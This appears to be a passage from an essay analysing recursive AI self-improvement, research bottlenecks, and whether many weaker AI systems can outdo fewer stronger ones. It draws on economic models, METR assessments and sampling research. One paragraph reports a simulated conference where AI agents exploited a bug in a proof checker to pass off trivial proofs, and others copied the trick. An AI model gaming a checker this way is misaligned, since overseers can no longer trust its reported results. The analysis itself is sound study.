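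The paper also estimates how strong the loop is now. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7. If each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%, progress would keep accelerating without growth in computing power or human labour. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over roughly the period between those two releases, Anthropic's engineers came to estimate that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, below the 15% needed, and the paper considers the engineers' estimate too high.

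The 15% threshold assumes that r is 1. With Forethought's estimate of 1.4 from image recognition, the threshold would be 11%, still a little above 9%. The contribution of each extra point has also been growing, since early language models were almost useless to researchers. The calculation is evidence that the loop could not sustain itself over that period, but much weaker evidence about the next few years.

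### Has AI research sped up?

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

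These figures apply to tasks with clear specifications, and progress on vaguer work may have been slower. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

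Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that AI research has already reached its limit. But Anthropic's computing power kept growing, so the assessment does not show what would happen if that growth stopped.

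A doubling in speed is also too small to show how high the ceiling is. Under the formula, with equal weights and fixed computing power, doubling the speed of progress takes 4 times as much labour if ρ is 0 and 5.2 times as much if ρ is −0.4. Nobody knows precisely enough how much AI has added to Anthropic's research labour to distinguish between the two.

The amount of code that engineers produce is a poor measure of research progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR explains why research may have sped up far less. Faster coding lets a team test more ideas, but if the team finds good ideas only about as often as before, most of the extra code has little value. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the other half went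 on work that had to keep pace with it, even instant coding could only double the output.

Google DeepMind's experience fits this explanation. Two main findings in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) are that AI research and development has not significantly accelerated from end to end, and that AI has automated some parts of the work while humans remain involved. If the parts that still need people set the pace, human attention may have limited progress at Google as much as computing power did.

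A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This need not be a contradiction, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need steadily more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate.

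Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, similarly argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* implies a much smaller shortfall, since the 15% needed is only 1.7 times 9%. On that paper's figures, Naam's range would mean that AI made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points, instead of four times. That lower range is believable, because technical workers in another METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

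In September 2026, before METR's assessment came out, Naam argued, among other things, that progress showed no sign of accelerating. That no longer holds for Anthropic. His conclusion about the loop could still be right, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can speed up research. Such a loop gives a limited boost for each addition of chips or people, and the acceleration fades when the additions stop.

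A direct test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests using AI labour to make this cheaper, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The survey would probably reveal little about the ceiling, because no manager could judge such small differences. If labour and computing power have equal weights, doubling the researchers alone speeds up progress by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 38% if it is −0.4. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be 10 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 3.9 times as fast if it is −0.4. No company could hire enough people to test this, but a developer could use copies of its own model.

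## When can a greater number make up for lower ability?

In the equal-budget comparison, the larger side runs weaker systems so that it can afford more of them. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) gives a price per million tokens of $0.05 for the 4-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen3 and $0.36 for the 32-billion-weight version. The same money buys about seven times as many tokens from the smaller model. In the running example, the ratio is a thousand to one.

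Whether a greater number of workers can make up for lower ability depends on how a task combines their efforts. If workers translate different documents, their efforts add up. If they are all looking for the same key, only the best effort counts, because one success is enough. If each of them packs one parachute for the same jump team, a single badly packed parachute can be fatal. Most large projects include all three kinds of work.

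### When efforts add up

In routine work, total output is the number of systems multiplied by what each one gets done, so an owner should buy whichever system does more good work per dollar. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) compares models by cost per successfully completed task. At the Qwen3 prices, and with equal tokens per attempt, the small model is the better buy if it succeeds more than about a seventh as often as the large one.

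This assumes that a failure costs only the price of another attempt. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents with the small model, which succeeds 80% of the time, and 36 cents with the large model, which succeeds 95% of the time. If a person has to finish each failed job for $10, the average job costs $2.05 with the small model and $0.86 with the large one. The more capable model can therefore be cheaper even for routine work, if mistakes are expensive to fix.

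### When only the best attempt counts

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, and someone can always recognise a success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system has no chance of succeeding at a task, the chance of success stays at zero however many attempts are made. If each independent attempt has a small probability p of succeeding, it takes about 0.7/p attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

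Dong and Shigida (2026) showed in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* that an owner whose budget covers many attempts at such a search should buy the system with the highest −ln(1 − p)/c, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c is its cost. Suppose a strong system solves a problem half the time and a weak one costs a thousandth as much per attempt. The weak system is the better buy if it succeeds more than about once in 1,440 attempts. If the strong system succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the weak one needs to succeed only about once in a million. Numbers can make up for a huge difference in ability, as long as the weaker system has some chance of success.

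Dong and Shigida also compared ways of spending up to $2 per problem on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site that checks answers automatically. Asking a model for many separate solutions solved more problems than giving the same model one long run in which it could test and debug its code, or three shorter runs with a third of the money each. This supports many short attempts over a few long ones, but it doesn't show that a weaker model can replace a stronger one.

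An average success rate can also overstate the benefit of making more attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that solves them 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

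With up to 10,000 attempts per problem, however, the model answered 98% of them correctly at least once, so p was tiny but not zero for most of the 44. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), human readers found valid reasoning behind almost all the correct answers they checked, even on questions that a model got right at most 10% of the time. But many of the 44 problems were harder than that.

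Adding different models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to fail on the same problems. Gemma-7B, another small model, also solved 38 of the 44 or so hardest problems less than 5% of the time. In a separate test with 500 real software faults, 26 defeated all 175 of the AI agents that developers had submitted. (A few of those 26 may be badly posed.)

Many attempts are better or worse instead of right or wrong, such as designs for an aircraft wing. Suppose their quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the best of n independent attempts should lie above the average, in standard deviations:

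expected best = (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4

The expected best result is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean for a thousand attempts and 4.87 for a million, a gain of about 1.6. Another hundredfold increase, to 100 million, would add only about 0.8.

Copies of one model gain less from extra attempts because their attempts are alike. If the correlation between attempts is 0.75, three quarters of the variance is common to all of them, and extra attempts can only exploit the remaining quarter. The standard deviation of that quarter is half the total, so going from a thousand attempts to a million raises the expected best result by about 0.8 standard deviations.

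A million weaker systems can therefore match the best work of a thousand more capable ones only if their average attempt is at most 1.6 standard deviations worse, or 0.8 with that correlation. A greater number helps more when a few attempts are far better than the rest, as may be true of inventions. For example, if the chance that an attempt exceeds a quality of x is proportional to 1/x³, making a thousand times as many attempts makes the best one about ten times as good.

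### When nobody can tell which attempt is best

A correct answer is of little use if its owner can't pick it out from a million wrong ones. Iyengar considers a checker that accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, after which the owner submits one of the accepted answers at random. However many attempts the owner makes, the chance of submitting a correct answer cannot exceed:

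t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose the checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A weak system that is right 1% of the time can then reach at most 16% accuracy, because most of the answers that pass are wrong. A thousand attempts are enough to reach that limit, so a million add nothing. A stronger system that is right 30% of the time has a limit of 89%. To match that, the weak system would need a checker that accepts only about one in every 850 wrong answers.

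The limit is severe in practice. On the 128 mathematics problems, the small model's most common answer was right only about 43% of the time, even though at least one of its answers was right for 98% of the problems. Adding checkers helps if they make different mistakes. On graduate-level science questions, using the majority of nine AI judgements instead of a single one raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points. On another set of mathematics problems, majority voting did not help, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judge models.

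Greater ability can also make checking harder. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that imperfect checkers limit the gains from repeated attempts. Iyengar confirmed that more capable models' wrong answers pass fixed tests more often. On one set of programming problems, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

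A large group may also find ways to cheat, because more attempts at a problem give more chances to find a weakness in its checker. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it rewrite a hard problem as a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott.

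One way to make up for lower ability is to have a few stronger systems judge the answers of many weaker ones. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took four answers to each problem from small models and asked a stronger model to choose when the answers disagreed. This was 3.5 to 5.9 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote on three sets of problems. When the small models judged their own answers in the same way, they did 2.2 to 3.3 points worse than the vote. About half the test problems had been altered, and the stronger model had already solved these while the researchers were preparing them, so an owner could have asked it for those answers directly. But the stronger model's judgement also helped on the original problems.

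### When one mistake spoils the result

A task with k steps that must all go right succeeds with probability q^k, where q is the reliability of each step. With 100 steps, a system that is 99.9% reliable at each step completes the task 90% of the time. At 99% reliability it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 95% only 0.6%. *When Is Smaller Greener?* cites this compounding as a reason to be careful about giving small models long tasks.

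A greater number of systems can still make up for lower ability if someone can check the work. With a perfect check after each step and up to three attempts at it, the system with 95% reliability would complete the chain 99% of the time. With a check only at the end, it would need about 170 runs per success on average. At a thousandth of the price per run, this would still cost less than a single run by the abler system. But at 90% reliability it would need nearly 38,000 runs, and the abler system would be much cheaper.

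Retrying doesn't help if a mistake does lasting damage, and then every extra system adds risk. Suppose each system independently has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking its owner's secrets. A side with a thousand systems has a 0.1% chance of a leak, and a side with a million has a 63% chance. An owner could reduce the risk by keeping the secrets from most of its systems, but those systems would then be less useful for some work.

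### When some tasks are out of reach

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, growth models that simply count researchers imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's own model avoids this by dividing research into tasks, only some of which AI can do. It defines capability as the share of tasks AI can do, and treats extra copies as extra efficiency on those tasks.

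If AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply the research capacity of a fixed human staff by at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At the paper's preferred σ of 0.61, the limit is a factor of about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90%.

The table applies the model to two sides that each employ 1,000 human researchers. It assumes that an AI system does as much as a person on any task it can do, and gives each side's research capacity as the equivalent number of human researchers.

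| Share of tasks that AI can do | With 1,000 AI systems | With 1,000,000 AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 5,800 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 207,000 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 959,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a side with a thousand times as many systems as its rival has less than three times the capacity. More capable AI would greatly help the larger side, because most of its systems had too little useful work, but it would not help the smaller side, whose people and systems were already fully occupied.

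For the same reason, an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware needs progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that need people hold research back. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. The paper measures each kind of progress with a ratio like Forethought's r. The efficiency ratio is how many times efficiency doubles when total research doubles, and the capability ratio is how many times the limit set by human tasks doubles for the same increase in research. Progress keeps accelerating only if both ratios are above one.

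The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but the 95% intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22. Both ratios were above one in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the lower ratio in 80%. The paper warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. Neither condition depends on how much hardware a side has, so in this model a side with more systems starts with faster research, but the extra systems alone can't make a fading acceleration last.

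The estimates are fragile. One source puts efficiency growth at about 9% a year, while another implies that efficiency more than triples. The capability estimate is based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, so it assumes that the tasks AI can't yet do differ only in being longer. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, and it still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task. AI that chooses research directions better than any person therefore counts only as a cheaper way to choose them.

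### Judgement in choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this kind of judgement directly. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist harmful requests. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. Claude Opus 4.8 always wrote the code and ran the experiments, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours, running one experiment at a time.

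Twenty-four human experts did the same job under the same limits, with at least two on each task. The best human result on each task became the standard. A model that reaches that result in half the chip time has a compute multiplier of two.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

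Better judgement saves computing power because a good researcher skips uninformative experiments. More copies of a poor researcher mostly produce more proposals, all of which need chips to test. A multiplier of 2.3 from better judgement has the same effect as 2.3 times the computing power for experiments. Where a shortage of experiments limits research speed, that multiplier raises the limit 2.3-fold, while extra copies cannot raise it.

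Extra thinking can make up for some of the difference in ability. Jaffe and Sherburn had an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the increase could be due to chance. The test couldn't distinguish the resulting multiplier from Opus 5.5's, but the older model cost 42% more to run, so the abler model was the cheaper way to get the same judgement in this case.

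The multiplier applies to experiments run one after another. Extra chips only allow more experiments in each round, so a side with many chips could still fall behind a rival that chooses better ideas each round.

The tasks also had a clear score and quick feedback, which made them easier to judge than most research. When the researchers hid the score on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. None of the 540 final submissions examined contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have needed one. The models also did not have to choose which problems were worth solving, a skill that may be harder to learn and matter more.

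### Can a group become more able than its members?

The weaker systems considered so far mostly work separately. Genewein and colleagues consider how a large group of AI systems could become superintelligent even if each member is only about as able as a person. They draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, with beliefs and goals that differ from its members'. A research institute, for example, can solve problems that require knowledge of more fields than any one person could master. AI systems might form similar groups through markets, where prices guide each system to the work it does best, or through central direction. An AI chief executive could talk to every worker directly, so the group would need fewer layers of management.

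Some evidence suggests that groups help even on an equal budget. On three types of task in *SwarmBench* (2026), a group of agents outperformed a single agent with the same budget, although the larger budget needed to match the group also improved the single agent's results on most tasks. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), teams built from small models were about as accurate as much larger models working alone. A team using a model with 8 billion weights took an average of 7.9 seconds per question, compared with 32.9 seconds for a model with 32 billion. Much of the time saving came from giving each agent a short, simple part of the job.

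Human groups also benefit because their members learn different things. Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation among today's AI systems is often superficial, since developers typically give the same general model different instructions. Most of the gains come from working in parallel, and it is unclear how much more identical models can achieve together than separately. The low effective team sizes measured for copies of one model are a reason to doubt that they can achieve much more.

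A group of copies may also lack an idea it needs. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern AI model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism.

But people did get from that knowledge to general relativity, over more than two centuries. Each generation solved the problems it could, tested the answers and passed on the useful ones, so a discovery that was impossible in 1650 was possible by 1915. A group of AI systems could improve its chances in the same way if it can divide a problem into steps its members can manage and recognise which steps are sound. Genewein and colleagues therefore allow that a group might get past a barrier that stops each of its members, but they leave open how many kinds of problem this would work for.

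## Would there be enough useful work for a million systems?

An owner with a thousand superhuman systems would put them on the thousand most valuable jobs it could find. With a million systems, it would have to take on less valuable jobs too. Suppose jobs are ranked by value, the best is worth $1 million a year, and every other job is worth $1 million divided by the square root of its rank. The thousandth job is then worth about $32,000 a year and the millionth $1,000. Together the first thousand jobs bring in about $62 million a year and the first million about $2 billion, so a thousand times as many systems create about 32 times as much value.

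The list of tasks in this invented example never runs out, but the owner may still want to stop partway down. Only the first 40,000 systems are worth having if each costs $5,000 a year to run, but all one million are worth having if the cost falls to $1,000.

### Does the work run out?

Some work comes in a fixed amount. An archive with ten million letters to transcribe needs no more transcribers once every letter is done. But demand for many kinds of work grows as the work gets cheaper. When translation costs $100 a page, a firm translates only its contracts. If the price falls to a cent, the firm also translates every e-mail, and some people translate novels that only they want to read. Economists use the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work.

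The extra work is usually less valuable, though. Someone who starts having e-mails translated only when the price drops from $100 to a cent values each translation at less than $100. A million systems would be unlikely to run out of work, but the last of them could easily be doing work of little value.

New inventions are the main exception, because they can add jobs at the top of the list. Nobody needed pilots before there were aeroplanes. If some of the million systems discover new technologies quickly enough, the others might always have valuable work.

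Economic models don't always allow for new kinds of work. The model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) has a fixed list of tasks, and inventions only provide better ways to do them. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. A job like repairing computers has no obvious place on such a list. Jones and Tonetti also explored a version with new kinds of goods, which was much more complicated but gave many of the same predictions.

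### Weak links

A job can also lose value because other work has not kept up with it. A restaurant whose cooks work instantly still serves only as many meals as its waiters can carry. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. In their model every task is essential, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3. (The formula is the one that gave AI research a ceiling when computing power was fixed, applied here to whole industries.)

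To measure how much weak links have mattered, they imagined that American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, actually grew by about 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Without new automation, 87% of that growth would not have happened. The machines would have become so good at their old tasks that those tasks cost almost nothing. Further improvements would then have barely affected total output.

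The size of the loss depends on the elasticity. At 0.1 it falls to 57%, and at 0.5 it rises to 134%, meaning productivity would have shrunk. A bigger weakness is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years, a step they call heroic. They estimate that, in business as a whole, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation advanced at half the pace ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points, and the 87% figure loses most of its support.

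Most of the historical gain came from giving machines new tasks. If this result is roughly right, an owner would probably gain little from extra systems that can only do what the first thousand already do.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some of today's work. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and infinitely productive software would raise total output by about 2% at an elasticity of one half, and by less at 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all paid labour, which is about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth.

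That last figure seems too low, because the calculation leaves the rest of the economy unchanged. The people whose work AI took over would presumably look for other jobs. If all the freed resources moved to the remaining tasks, and were as productive there as the resources already in use, the same formula would give a gain of about 78%. The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. But even 78% is a very small gain for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

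### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation leads to more automation. As the economy grows richer, it spends more on research, which produces better machines, which take over more tasks in both production and research. They run two versions, which differ in how fast machines improve.

In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American business since 1950. Growth speeds up so slowly that income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is a sign that the model has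 stopped describing anything real, but it shows that growth keeps accelerating.)

Even the faster version may be too slow for AI. The price of a given level of AI performance has recently been falling about 13-fold a year, far faster than 9.5%. In the model, faster improvement also makes machines cheaper than people at more tasks, so the acceleration would come sooner. But prices have fallen that fast only for work AI can already do, so they don't show how soon AI will be able to care for a confused patient at night or rewire an old house, two of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to need people for decades.

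### What determines how much a research field speeds up

Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist with the same surname, applies similar reasoning to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He argues that three things determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks hold the work back.

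He measures the strength of the bottleneck with a parameter θ (theta). In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated a θ of about −1 for the typical field, which corresponds to an elasticity of one half. They compared teams of people, not people and machines, so the figure may not carry over to AI. With that value, and with the research budget held fixed, his model gives:

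speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/√c)²

Here s is the share of the budget previously spent on the tasks AI takes over, and c is the factor by which AI cuts their cost.

PaperBench, a 2025 test of machine-learning research, divides the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system at the time could do 21% of them. Jones takes labour to be about two thirds of research spending. If every human task costs the same, s is 21% of two thirds, or 0.14. The first row of the table uses that share, and the other rows show what happens as AI takes over more.

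| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | AI 100 times cheaper than people | AI 100,000 times cheaper | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 6.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 |

When AI can do only 21% of the tasks, making it a thousand times cheaper speeds up research by another 3%. Raising the share of tasks it can do from 21% to 90% helps far more. Today's systems can do much more than 21% of this work, so the first row is out of date as a forecast, but the comparison still holds.

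The table assumes that chips and other equipment don't improve. Jones also considers a more extreme case, in which every machine used in research, including telescopes and centrifuges, becomes infinitely productive. Research could then be up to 225 times as fast if AI did 90% of the human tasks, but only 4 times as fast if it did a quarter of them. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to do about half of the human tasks, however many "cheap geniuses" were available.

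He thinks past experience is evidence of strong bottlenecks. A computer can do a statistical calculation in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced thousands of times faster. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, solved an important problem in biology without greatly speeding up drug design. These examples show what happens when machines take over a few tasks, but they are weaker evidence about systems that could do nearly all the thinking in a field, because no field has had such systems.

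### When fields speed one another up

Both Joneses expect the slowest work to hold back the rest. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more dramatic conclusion by modelling how progress in one field helps others. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more software. The economy provides a second source of feedback, since higher output pays for more research.

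Fields that would slow down separately can therefore accelerate together. Suppose that a 10% gain in software makes possible a further 7% gain in software, and that hardware works the same way. On its own, each field makes gains of 10%, 7%, 4.9% and so on, which die out. Now suppose that a 10% gain in either field also adds 4% to the other. If both start with a gain of 10%, each gains 11% in the next round and about 12% in the one after that. (These figures are invented, but they show why estimates for one field at a time can miss an explosion.)

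Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Their simulation assumes that AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, with parameters chosen to match recent trends in AI. In the simulation, growth reaches a singularity, meaning it becomes infinite, within six years.

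The 5% is surprisingly small. In Benjamin Jones's formula with θ at −1, automating 5% of the human tasks in a field would speed it up by at most 7%. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would probably agree, because growth in their model explodes once the last weak links are gone. The two groups disagree mostly about timing, which depends on how fast AI takes over work outside software.

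Feedback between fields would make the extra systems more valuable to the side with a million. They could work on chips, robots, power stations and materials at the same time, and success in each would create more useful work in the others. But some of that work takes place in factories and laboratories, where the systems would also need equipment.

### What happened when AI made code cheap

Software is a useful test because AI has changed it more than any other industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work unsupervised.

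With all the tools together, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests (requests for colleagues to review changes and add them to a project). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions that users can install).

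Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, since people still had to review the code and prepare the releases. Their results imply an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI output and human effort. Another possible explanation is that AI tools write longer code for the same job, in which case the 17-fold increase in lines overstates the increase in useful work.

They also looked at finished products in four online stores for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, and more slowly on Google Play. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may have been worse, or people may need longer to find the good ones, and the data are not enough to determine which. The data also exclude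 software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company with 802 developers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. They met the target in ten months: the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

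Not all of that was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI use accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive people may simply have used AI more.

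The company had to pay more and more for each addition to output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request increased more than tenfold. Some of that increase came from developers switching from Cursor, another AI tool, whose cost is not in the figures. Total spending on AI therefore probably rose less than twentyfold, but still seems to have risen much faster than output.

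Code review came under the most pressure. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not undo changes more often than before. That is encouraging, but the rate of undone changes is a crude measure of quality, and the study did not measure how much the added code was worth to customers.

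Superhuman systems could presumably review code better than people do, so this bottleneck may not last. Some firms already want to remove it. StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that humans must not review code, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The lack of extra users could be harder to fix. A million systems could write, check and release a million apps in a day, but people would have no extra time to use them.

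### Work that thinking cannot hurry

Clinical trials are a bottleneck in drug development that better reviewers would not remove. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) says that trials take something like seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Doctors have to give the drug to patients and wait to see whether they get better or have side effects. If a company spent five years finding a drug and seven years testing it, AI that found the drug instantly would cut the total from twelve years to seven. As Amdahl's law implies, if a thousand systems were already enough to make the first stage nearly instant, a million would do no better.

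Teslo points out that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for decades even as scientific tools became far more powerful, a trend known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). She also cites "baby KJ", whose life doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made only for him. Scientists know how to make similar treatments for other children, but manufacturing costs, partly due to regulation, make this difficult.

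These examples show that knowledge is often not enough, but more of it can still help. Teslo notes that the decline in drug productivity seems to have eased in the past decade, partly because genetics helped companies predict which drugs would work. Companies also moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where approval is often easier. If AI raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if the trials were no shorter.

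AI systems could also recruit patients, prepare applications to regulators and look for early signs that a drug is failing. Much of the delay comes from rules and administration, which governments could change. Even then, learning what a drug does to people over five years takes five years, unless there is a reliable way to predict it. Predicting it would require data from people, and trials are one of the main sources of that data.

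The side with a million systems could test many more drugs at once if it had the money and the patients. Testing a thousand drugs at a billion dollars each would cost a trillion dollars. At some point, the owner would get more from paying for another trial than from running another hundred thousand systems to suggest drugs to test.

### Can systems in a data centre learn about the world?

Reed (2026) makes a similar argument about learning in general in *The Goodhart Singularity*. AI systems become good at what they can practise, and AI companies have little practice material outside programming. Programmers left behind an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares this to teaching a computer chess from commentary without showing it any games.

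More efficient learning would not help if the relevant data did not exist. Reed doubts that simulations could supply it, because systems in a data centre would have no way to check whether they were improving at the real task. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on one well-known benchmark. Some facts also don't exist until someone acts, such as how customers react to a new product once it is on sale.

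Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the same worry and concludes that missing data would slow progress without stopping it. Its main argument distinguishes a trained model from the method used to train it. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning method behind AlphaZero, a game-playing program, produced expert players of both games. AI researchers in a data centre could therefore develop a method that learns as efficiently as a person, test it on many kinds of digital work, and then use it on jobs it had not been tested on.

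Such a method would need data from each job, but perhaps not much. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share these records because their private knowledge protects them from competitors, but Forethought expects many to agree if the AI trained on their data works only for them. Forethought guesses that, in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of an intelligence explosion.

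The distinction between models and methods is a good answer to the claim that AI would need millions of examples of every job. The recordings are a weaker answer to Reed's point about feedback. Three hundred years of experience gathered in four months contains no outcome that takes longer than four months to appear. The recordings would teach a system how doctors run a trial, but not whether a drug they had just started testing works. Old records would fill some of the gap, but only for drugs and products people had already tried.

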